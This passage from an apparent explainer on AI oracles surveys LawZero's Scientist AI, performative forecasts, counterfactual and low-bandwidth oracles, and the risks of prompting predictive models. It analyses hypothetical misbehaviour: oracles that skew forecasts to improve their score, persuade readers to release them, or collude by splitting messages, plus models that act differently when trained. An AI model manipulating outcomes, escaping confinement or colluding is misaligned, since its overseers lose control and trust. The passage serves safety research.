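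The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. Training has no signal that identifies dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. In one plausible accident, most safety questions in the data have the answer "harmless", and an early predictor reduces its error by giving that answer to nearly everything.

The safety argument also assumes that a predictor's answers are safe in combination, which may be false even if the predictor is perfect. An answer that adds 0.005 to the log-odds of an outbreak falls well below a threshold of 0.5, but a thousand such answers would raise the chance of an outbreak from 0.1% to about 13% if their effects added up. Bengio's team say that deployers must check for this, and suggest giving the system a risk budget that covers all its answers together.

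Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band. Finding none would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because networks with random settings almost never predict well, which makes the low-error bands that matter most hard to sample. The paper also has a weaker result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. With unlimited computing, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is, but this gives little assurance about a predictor whose training has to end.

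### Objections and replies

Bengio's team respond to the worry about inner optimisers by arguing that one could cause the harms they consider only through a pattern of false all-clears, which their bound already counts. This argument depends on an accurate estimate of R_shell. A single inner optimiser could produce thousands of matching errors, so an estimate that treats those errors as independent would greatly understate the danger.

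A predictor's answers might also omit information it represents internally. Its internal activity could track the slurry leak while its stated probability of safe water stayed at 92%. Getting a model to output this information is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, set out in 2021. This is hard partly because people can train a model only on answers they can check. On those questions, a model that predicts what people will conclude can score as well as one that outputs what it represents internally.

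LawZero's design addresses part of this problem. A question in factual form is about whether the water is safe, not what the council would say about it. The explainer must state its proposed causes in words, and the predictor's probabilities for them help determine the final figure. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should be inconsistent with the other probabilities, and training penalises that inconsistency. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

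That distinction does little to help the villager, because if the predictor's answer leaves out the leak, she still reads that the water is probably safe. The July paper acknowledges that some internal representations may have no equivalent in words, and that ELK remains only partly solved. The problem is likely to be worst in fields where a network predicts better than any argument people can follow.

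Exact Bayesian inference is also infeasible, because no computer can weigh every possible theory of the world. Bengio's team reply that their accuracy claims describe what happens as data and computing power grow, and that cautious users should leave a margin for error. For example, if the predictor's figures are always within 3 percentage points of the posterior, someone who needs a posterior of at least 90% should require a reported figure of at least 93%.

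The paper also proves that serious overconfidence, such as reporting a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, becomes rare with enough training. But the proof assumes that the predictor converges on the posterior for nearly all the questions people ask. It doesn't show how much computing this takes, and the predictor could still give overconfident answers to unusual questions. The team adds that too little computing makes a predictor less accurate but gives it no reason to steer anyone.

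The last major objection is that the predictor may misinterpret the factual form. Most writing consists of claims, so the predictor will rarely see a plain fact outside mathematics and the sciences. It might learn to read "the water is safe" as "the council believes the water is safe", which explains the council's leaflet just as well. Bengio's team expect the predictor to learn the intended reading because one fact can explain many records at once, such as the leaflet, a clean laboratory test and a summer with no stomach upsets.

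The paper treats this as a premise to validate by experiment. Researchers could, for example, ask the same question in different languages, or compare the predictor's answers about a fact with its answers about what people say. The premise is weakest on subjects where nobody can measure anything. The paper does not guarantee that the system would converge on the truth about moral questions.

### Exclusions, outside criticism and results so far

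The safety case covers only aims that arise inside the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* excludes people's misuse of an honest predictor, which is why Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to it. It also excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, agents built on top of the predictor, hostile prompts, rigged training data and interactions between several predictors. If the 86% estimate is released and slurry has leaked into the well, the villager may fall ill, and that would not contradict any theorem in the paper.

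*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the consequences of the programme succeeding haven't been thought through, and predicts the same kinds of alignment failure as with agentic AI. It also argues that the method would fall short in both practice and theory, and that the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself is philosophically difficult. The July 2026 design does include a partial self-model, since the predictor must forecast the effects of its own released answers.

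Bengio defended the programme in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that making a system honest requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio also says the new architecture need not cost more and might be more capable, and he now believes it can be extended to agents. Wiblin also mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice. They fear that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

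LawZero plans to use the system first as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Timing is therefore a serious problem, because LawZero has to keep pace with the most capable AI agents. It began with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

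LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing to help it train and evaluate core components at scale. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a frontier-sized version. LawZero can't simply convert an existing frontier model because the predictor starts from random settings, although the July paper suggests such conversions as experiments.

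Experimental evidence is scarce. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental paper, which tests existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and then asked it which one. The models answered easily, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. Models that can detect training might behave differently during it. This matters for safety testing in general, but the paper doesn't show whether LawZero's design works. No results from a trained Scientist AI had come to light by December 2026. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

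## Predictions that change what they predict

A public forecast is accurate only if it accounts for how people will react to it. The scaffold in LawZero's design therefore searches for a figure that will still be correct after people have read it. There may be several such figures, or none, and an oracle that maximises its expected accuracy may announce a figure that is not one of them.

### Reaction functions and fixed points

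Suppose an island's energy office publishes an oracle's estimate of the chance that the petrol stations will run dry this weekend. If the office says nothing, the chance is 40%. A forecast of 0% reassures drivers and lowers the chance to 30%. A forecast of 100% sends them all out to fill their tanks and raises it to 80%. If the chance rises evenly in between, then announcing p makes it

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

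This is the *reaction function*, f(p), which gives the probability of an event after someone announces the forecast p. A forecast is *performative* if it changes the probability of the event it describes. At a *fixed point*, f(p) = p, so the forecast is still correct after the announcement. The island's only fixed point is 60%. If the office announces 50%, the true chance becomes 55%, and if it announces 70%, the true chance becomes 65%.

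Social scientists once disagreed about whether a correct public forecast of human behaviour was possible. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, recounts how Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, answered the sceptics in 1954 with a theorem about continuous functions. For a single probability, the proof can be shown on a graph of the true chance against the announced one, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at 0% and ends on or below it at 100%, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere unless it jumps. They meet exactly once if each extra percentage point in the forecast always moves the true chance by less than some fixed fraction of a point.

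### Several forecasts that would all come true

Stronger reactions can produce several fixed points. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. A forecast of 10% proves accurate because it frightens investors off, and a forecast of 90% proves accurate because it attracts money and effort. A forecast of 80% is also accurate, but it is unstable because small errors grow. In Heitzig's formula for the reaction, announcing 82% makes the true chance about 82.3%, and announcing 78% makes it about 77.6%.

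Accuracy alone doesn't determine which figure to announce. When a forecast p is correct, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% but 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. An oracle judged on accuracy would avoid 80% and be indifferent between the other two, although the company would probably fail after one and succeed after the other. If the oracle had even a slight preference about the startup, it could act on it without giving an inaccurate forecast, so checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

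Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a similar case in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, which gives fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts again tie on squared error. But if the highest fixed point were 92%, its expected error would be only 0.074, and the forecast that causes the run would score best. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a fixed point between two others never scores best under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected score is highest only when the forecast equals the true probability. Such rules therefore reward extreme forecasts, which make the outcome more certain.

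### Why a false forecast can score best

Even with a single fixed point, the most accurate forecast may not get the best score, as happened with the ferry company's oracle. The island example shows why this is so common. The expected squared error is again the forecast's inaccuracy, (p − f(p))², plus the remaining uncertainty about the event, f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Forecast | True chance once announced | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected squared error |
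|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The two parts add up to 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 100%. An oracle that minimises its expected error therefore announces that a shortage is certain. This raises the true chance of a shortage to 80%, compared with 60% under the honest forecast and 40% if the office had said nothing.

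The oracle can score better by announcing a probability slightly away from the fixed point than by answering honestly. If it announces 62%, the true chance becomes 61%. The inaccuracy adds only 0.0001 to its expected penalty, because squaring a small error makes it tiny, while the lower uncertainty subtracts 0.0021. Some small exaggeration like this improves the score at almost any fixed point.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every case, even when the reaction is weak enough to leave only one fixed point. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%. McCarthy's 1956 work on scoring rules explicitly assumed that forecasts don't influence outcomes, according to *Conditional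 Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

The best-scoring forecast can be further from the truth when people react to it more strongly. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event misses the true chance by at most half the slope of the reaction function. The island's slope is 0.5, so the limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual miss is 20. With a slope of 0.1, the limit would be 5 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The reactions were invented and linear, so the simulations don't show how large the error would be for real forecasts of bank runs or elections.

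### Changing the score or the training

Developers could try to design a better score. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on how strongly people react. But these rules penalise the same mistake very differently at different probabilities. The paper compares this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and proves that every rule offering the same guarantee has a similar defect. An AI trained on such a score might forecast well near two-thirds and poorly near one-half.

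When several fixed points exist, these rules also always favour either the highest or the lowest. For the bank, a designer would presumably want the lowest, but would have to decide before training. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate events, but within a model of yes-or-no predictions that includes audits.

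A different approach keeps the ordinary score but treats each outcome as if the forecast could not affect it, as gradient training did with the ferry forecasts. The island's office could do this by announcing, in each round, the chance of a shortage that resulted from its previous announcement. If it first announced 0%, its next forecasts would be 30%, 45%, 52.5% and so on, approaching 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several methods of this kind lead to fixed points or close to them. Prediction markets also get close to fixed points if each trader is small, because no trader gains much from influencing the event.

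This removes the reward for exaggeration but leaves the choice between fixed points to chance. The startup's forecasts would drift to 10% from any starting point below 80%, and to 90% from any above it. A developer who set the first forecast at 50% because it seemed neutral would have made the company likely to fail. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider this safer than an oracle that selects the fixed point to improve its score, because nothing in the procedure searches for an outcome.

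### Rewarding only unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose removing the oracle's influence from the cases that determine its reward. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it would gain the most from escaping its confinement, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

Their *counterfactual oracle* gives its answer before a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. Usually, the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, the answer is erased. Nobody reads it, but an automated system stores a copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

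R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity that the question asks about, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 otherwise. The best answer is 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that talked its reader into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because the oracle is rewarded only when it has no reader.

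On the island, the counterfactual oracle would report 40%, the chance of a shortage if the office says nothing. That figure helps an official decide whether to publish a warning. But if she publishes the figure, drivers react and the true chance rises to 50%.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When people did see it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a baseline profit of 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. For the public forecast to be correct, it would have had to be 10.5, the solution to x = 4.2 + 0.6x. As training continued, the network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on public ones.

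Heitzig objects that a counterfactual forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it, which is not the world its reader is in. A reader who knows the reaction function can correct for this herself, as anybody could with the fictional companies. But she will rarely know how a whole country's drivers or investors would respond to each possible forecast, and the oracle can probably predict this better than she can. The design is most useful when the answer has little effect on the event, or when the reader wants to know what would happen without an announcement.

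Relying on erased forecasts also requires many questions. If the office erased one forecast in a hundred, it would have to ask 100,000 questions to give the oracle 1,000 scored answers. Somebody wanted each erased answer, but nobody may read it, even if the question is urgent. The automated system also needs an outcome to score each answer against. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors would have to test it in the erased cases too, without having seen the oracle's opinion of it.

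The protection depends on the oracle pursuing the reward it was given and being unable to manipulate the system that scores it. An inner optimiser with some other goal might still use the answers people read to pursue it, even though those answers earn no reward.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The deployer writes a list of permitted outputs, which could be just "yes" and "no". If the designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they could instead permit any message shorter than that. The oracle may still prefer an answer that would lead to its release, but the permitted outputs don't include one.

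The reward must cover only the current question, and the oracle must be myopic, meaning that it cares only about that reward. An oracle that cared about its total reward could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers. It is hard to verify that an oracle is myopic.

To ask which stock on a list will perform best next week, the deployer could use the reward

R = (number of stocks − rank of the chosen stock) / (number of stocks − 1).

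If the oracle chooses among five stocks, it earns 1 for picking the one that performs best, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst. But buyers may bid up whichever stock it names, so even a short answer can change the outcome it predicts. If the oracle is asked whether the island will run out of petrol, a "yes" might cause as much panic as a detailed report.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that the answer doesn't affect, or whose best answer stays the same after people have heard it. They call the latter kind *top answer preserving*. For example, a bookseller might ask which novel will sell the most copies next month. Without an announcement, the leading novel would sell 50,000 copies and the runner-up 30,000. If being named adds 5,000 sales, naming the runner-up wouldn't make it the bestseller, so the question is suitable. If being named adds 25,000, the runner-up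 would sell 55,000, so either answer would come true and the oracle's choice would determine the bestseller. The bookseller would need some idea of the size of this effect to know in advance whether the question is suitable.

Some questions have no obvious outcome to score. For example, if the oracle recommends one research project from a list, the deployer could fund that project and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. The deployer has to pay for two projects, though. The comparison can be subjective, but that gives the oracle a reason to choose work that will impress the judge.

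The restriction also does not change the oracle's incentives. The oracle still gets a higher reward when certain things happen after people read its answer, so it chooses from the list to make those things more likely. The design is only as safe as the worst answer on the list, and a list short enough for people to check may be too short to be informative.

### Choosing a fixed point by a stated rule

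*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* separates forecasting people's reactions from deciding what to announce. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system announced a given figure. It treats the announcement as an *intervention*, a change imposed from outside that carries no information about its causes. If it treated an announcement of 100% as evidence, it might conclude that a fuel tanker had sunk, since that would explain such a confident forecast. An announcement treated as an intervention can change only what the predictor expects to happen afterwards, such as queues at the pumps.

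Each of these questions has one well-defined answer, so the predictor never has to choose a fixed point. The scaffold makes that choice, and if several figures would still be correct once announced, it must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. Heitzig lists some of the team's suggested criteria, including measures of calibration and a preference for the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the second criterion would select 10% over 90%.

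Sometimes no figure qualifies. Suppose the island's government rations petrol only when the forecast is 50% or more, and rationing cuts the chance of a shortage from 70% to 20%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any other forecast is too high. In such cases, the team would let the scaffold choose the figure with roughly the smallest mismatch. If forecasts are whole percentages, this is 49%, which is off by 21 points, while 50% is off by 30. But announcing 49% means no rationing and a 70% chance of a shortage, so a rule based only on accuracy would select the worse result for the people reading the forecast.

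A rule that considers harm could avoid this, but the deployer would then be choosing forecasts partly for their effects. Writing the rule down lets outsiders see and criticise that choice, but they may also react to the rule itself. If depositors learn that the newspaper always publishes the more reassuring of two possible forecasts, they may stop being reassured by it, and 10% may no longer be a fixed point.

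The guardrail can also block forecasts that people want. If a petrol shortage counts as a harmful event, announcing a forecast of 60% instead of staying silent raises the log-odds of a shortage by 0.81. This is above the threshold of 0.5 used for the village well, so the scaffold would withhold the forecast. Drivers who know how the system works might take the silence as bad news and fill their tanks anyway, so the predictor must also estimate how people would react to a withheld forecast.

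All of this depends on knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody has made. If the office always announces 60%, it never observes what drivers do after hearing 90%. The team suggest creating small situations in which predictions influence events and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how well those results would carry over to a bank run.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

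Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of choosing between fixed points. In this view, a forecast's influence isn't a fault, because people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. The danger is the oracle's freedom to choose between answers that would all be correct, which a capable system might learn to use to favour some outcome. Having a fixed rule determine the whole set removes that freedom.

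The rule can't just require the true probability to fall inside the announced set. For the startup, announcing only 10% would meet that requirement, and so would announcing only 90%, so the original choice between them would remain. Announcing the full range from 0% to 100% would also meet it, but would give the founder no information.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader might settle on one part of the answer and act as though the oracle had reported only that part. The reported set C should contain exactly the probabilities that could result from this:

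C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here C′ is any subset of the set, including the empty one, and f(C′) is the probability of the event if people act on that subset. The empty subset represents an oracle that gives no answer, so the set always includes the event's probability in that case. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. Heitzig proves that one always exists, using a theorem about functions whose output never shrinks when their input grows. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the set contains a single probability.

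The calculation starts with the case where no prediction is given. On the island, the chance is then 40%, so 40% belongs in the set. If drivers act on 40%, the chance becomes 50%, so 50% belongs too. Acting on 50% leads to 55%, acting on 55% leads to 57.5%, and so on towards 60%. Heitzig also has a version that reports a continuous range. If drivers who hear a range react no more strongly than they would to some figure inside it, the answer for the island is 40–60%. Whichever figure in the range they act on, the true chance ends up between 50% and 60%, so the answer remains correct.

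The same island would receive quite different forecasts from these designs:

| How the answer is chosen | Announced | Chance of a shortage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | Nothing | 40% |
| Lowest expected squared error | 100% | 80% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 50% |
| Fixed point | 60% | 60% |
| Heitzig's range | 40–60% | 50–60% |

The range is correct and, for this question, narrow enough to be helpful. The result for the startup is less tidy. Heitzig assumes that silence gives the company a 40% chance, and that a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chances back towards that figure. The smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with isolated values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because reactions that begin at 40% lead down to the pessimistic fixed point and never reach the optimistic ones.

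An alternative version includes every fixed point from the start and gives the founder a range of 10–90%. This treats success and failure more evenly, but it would hardly help an investor decide whether to put money in. In Heitzig's example, hearing this range also leaves the founder with about a 41% chance of success, far below the 90% that a confident forecast would have produced.

The designer therefore still affects outcomes by choosing which version to use, but she chooses once, for all questions, before anyone knows which companies or banks the oracle will discuss. This makes it much harder for a system to use the rule to favour a particular result. The method also needs the reaction function, including how people respond to ranges, and a predictor with biased estimates of those reactions would produce a biased range. So far, only proofs and this worked example support the proposal,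 and it has not been tested on real readers.

Heitzig presents the method as a possible selection rule for LawZero's scaffold. A guardrail could then use the top of the range as its estimate of harm when deciding whether to release an answer, withhold it or refer it to someone else. This would make the guardrail more cautious when the harm is uncertain, but a wide range could lead it to block many harmless answers.

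### Several oracles at once

These designs can fail when more than one oracle answers the same question. Suppose the island's office uses two counterfactual oracles and, if it erases the first one's answer, asks the second and publishes that answer instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle may anticipate the substitution. Its reward then comes from a weekend when drivers hear the second oracle's forecast.

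If the office treats the second oracle the same way, each must predict how drivers will react to the other's answer:

o₁ = f(o₂) and o₂ = f(o₁).

The only solution on the island is for both to report 60%, the fixed point that the counterfactual design was supposed to avoid. For the startup, both could report 10% or both could report 90%, so there is again a choice between fixed points. The office can prevent this by never asking again after an erasure, but it has much less control over whether a newspaper puts the same question to its own oracle.

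Two low-bandwidth oracles can produce a dangerous message together even if each one's answer is short enough to be safe. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 different answers, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could get the first 5 bits from one oracle and the last 5 from another. Each half would be safe to read alone, but together the halves might form a message that persuades the reader to release both oracles. The arrangement is safe only if the designers can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. Many questions can't be divided this way, because half an answer often can't be checked by itself.

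A published rule for choosing fixed points works best if everyone uses the same rule. The founder's bank might use an oracle that selects the lowest fixed point, while her investors use one that selects the highest. She would then hear forecasts of both 10% and 90%. If everyone acted on the average, 50%, Heitzig's formula would give the company about a 42% chance of success, and both forecasts would be wrong.

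## Choosing questions and checking answers

The island's energy office asked only for the probability that the petrol stations would run dry, and by Monday everyone would know whether they had. People could also ask an oracle to design a machine or reorganise a country. Some of these requests are far riskier than others, even if the same system answers them all honestly.

### Predictions and problems

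In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and colleagues distinguish predictions from problems. To get a prediction, the user asks what would happen if somebody took a particular action, such as raising fuel duty by 5p a litre. To pose a problem, the user asks how to achieve a result, such as raising another £2 billion in tax. A finance minister who asks for the prediction has already chosen the plan, and the oracle only estimates its effects. If she poses the problem, the oracle searches for a plan and may find one she would have ruled out had she thought of it.

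She can blur this distinction by asking for many predictions. If she requests forecasts for 10,000 possible taxes and adopts the one with the highest predicted revenue, she has run the search herself, and she has probably picked a tax whose forecast is too high. Suppose every tax would really raise £2 billion, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of £100 million. The highest forecast will then be almost £400 million too high on average.

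Choosing plans by their forecasts can go wrong even when the forecasts are accurate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts what cameras will show. If its users always choose the action that leads to the largest number of happy people on camera, they could end up in a world where people merely look happy.

The 2012 paper advises people to prefer questions that are specific, that have answers somebody can check independently, and that lead to effects people can reverse. Three requests show how these tests work:

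| Request | Is it specific? | Can anyone check the answer independently? | Can people reverse the effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a better bulldozer | Yes, once engineers state the load, fuel use and permitted materials | Yes, from the drawings and then with a prototype | Mostly, because they can scrap the prototype |
| Forecast the revenue from a new fuel tax | Yes, if the question names the rate and the year | Partly: economists can make their own estimates now, and the accounts will show the revenue later | Mostly, because parliament can repeal the tax |
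| Design a new economic order | No, because people disagree about what would count as success | Only in parts | Hardly at all once firms, laws and savings depend on it |

The bulldozer question is a problem rather than a prediction, yet it passes the tests at least as well as the tax forecast. So classifying a question as a prediction or a problem gives only a rough idea of its risk.

The tax forecast also has a less obvious weakness, which is that nobody can check it against the accounts unless the government introduces the tax. If a gloomy forecast leads the minister to drop the plan, nobody finds out whether it was right, so an oracle that was too pessimistic about every new tax could go without a recorded error.

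Asking an oracle smaller questions is safer than asking it to design an economic order. People could ask, for example, what would happen to employment in one town if every adult received £500 a month for two years. The town could then try the payments, measure the result, and stop them if necessary. However, a hundred successful trials like this would not show how the hundred policies would work together across a whole country.

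### How wording selects what a model describes

A specific question can still get an answer to a different question. A language model that has learned only to predict text responds to a prompt by predicting what would come next in a document that began that way. Hubinger and colleagues compare its training data to footage from a camera pointed at the world. A prompt is like new footage, and the model infers what sort of world would have produced it and continues from there.

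A user can tell the model that a certain text exists, but not that the text is true. Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that no single solution exists. That is a sensible prediction, since most documents with that title would say something similar. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, but claiming to have a solution is easier than writing one.

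A prompt meant to describe a serious work may also fit a joke. For example, a textbook that claims to be definitive and comes with glowing endorsements could be an April Fools' post. The user can make this less likely by adding evidence, such as technical reviews, news coverage and a web address, or by stating that the book was still online a week later.

Asking for an article from a future date causes similar trouble. If the date is 2050, the model may predict what somebody today would write while pretending to be in 2050. In informal tests, an older version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper excerpts as fake when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. Developers could label all the training text with genuine dates, or train the model on documents in chronological order so that it always learns to predict documents later than those it has already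 seen. A model that did predict the future would be more useful, but it would also predict any dangerous AI systems in that future.

### When the likeliest author is a misaligned AI

An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, and almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in research. When a user asks for a paper far better than people are likely to write, the model may conclude that an AI wrote it. If that AI is misaligned (has aims its developers didn't intend), it might have written the paper to manipulate its readers, and the model would include that manipulation in its prediction.

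This depends on the request. As an example with invented figures, suppose the model assigns a 0.1% probability that a misaligned AI already exists in secret and writes whatever paper the user asks for. Suppose also that the only other possible authors are human.

| Requested paper | Chance that people write it this year | Chance that the predicted author is the misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| A modest improvement | 20% | 0.5% |
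| A major advance | 1% | 9% |
| A complete solution | 0.01% | 91% |

The misaligned AI is equally unlikely in every row. It becomes the best explanation for the complete solution only because people are even less likely to have written one.

A model's imitation of a misaligned AI can be a problem even if the model isn't superintelligent and its training data contains no text by such an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who does his best to act like a malicious superintelligence, and whose advice nobody should trust. The comparison gives more reason to distrust the model's answers than to expect a catastrophe. The imitation can be only as cunning as the model, so a model that can't write a convincing solution probably can't write a very convincing one that hides something harmful.

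It is also unclear how well this account describes today's chat assistants, which have had much further training. Hubinger and colleagues think that it may still apply to many of them. If so, the usual way of using these models is a poor choice, because it asks the model to continue a conversation with an AI. They recommend prompts that lead the model to predict people instead, and they discuss several ways to make a human author more likely:

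| Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Describe a world in which a war or a solar flare has destroyed the factories that make AI chips | A misaligned AI might already exist and have faked the description |
| Train the model only on old data and ask only about the past | It lacks recent knowledge and can answer fewer questions |
| Describe a world in which developers build AI by a safe method | Somebody must already know which method is safe |
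| Remove all AI-written text from the training data | Some may slip through, and a misaligned AI could get people to write what it wants |
| Divide the research into short pieces and request each one separately | Every extra piece is another chance to get a misaligned author |

The remedy of describing a disaster can backfire if the model assigns the disaster too low a probability. In the invented example, a misaligned AI has a 0.1% chance of existing. If the model assigns the war only a 0.01% chance, a faked report of the war is up to ten times as likely as a real one. The user should therefore describe only events to which the model assigns a fairly high probability, which limits how much such descriptions can help.

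Dividing the work has a similar limit. If each piece has a 0.5% chance of having a misaligned author and the chances are independent, a 200-piece project has a 63% chance of including at least one piece by a misaligned author. The researchers also can't build on finished pieces by pasting them into later prompts, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight looks even more like the work of an AI. The risk doesn't accumulate this way if the model already assigns a probability near 0 or 1 to the existence of misaligned AIs, since the pieces are then either all safe or all dangerous.

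The simplest remedy is to ask for less ambitious answers. Users could write a list of increasingly ambitious prompts, try them in order, and stop when the answers no longer improve. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes the system more likely to write what a misaligned author would, without improving the answer. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful wording could safely obtain anything a group of people could conceivably produce, but they don't expect it to work beyond that.

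### Formal proof

Users could instead accept that the author may be malicious and demand an answer that a machine can check. This is easiest in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer verifies every step, so a reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

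The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says he is most concerned about the proofs that were not checked in Lean, which make up more than half.

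The overall share of checked results may be of little use to a particular reader. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI had set a higher standard in August, when it published ten results with complete Lean proofs. Lean programmers write "sorry" wherever they leave a step unproved, and Quartz (2026) reports that the August files did not contain the word.

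Even a complete Lean proof shows only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Lean would accept a proof that every bulldozer with a negative weight is safe, because no such bulldozer exists. So someone must read the statement and decide whether it expresses what the user wanted to know, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

Lean also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

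Claims about how the model found a proof need separate evidence. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help users judge when it is likely to fail.

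Checking by machine can be fairly quick. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. But Hubinger and colleagues doubt that proofs can make a powerful oracle safe in general. Almost none of the answers people want from such a system have a known formal test, and a checking program may itself have flaws that a malicious author could exploit. They especially worry about people reading the output. A cautious operator could read only the statement and the verdict after a computer has checked the proof, but she would learn nothing about why the statement is true.

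### Experiments and forecasting records

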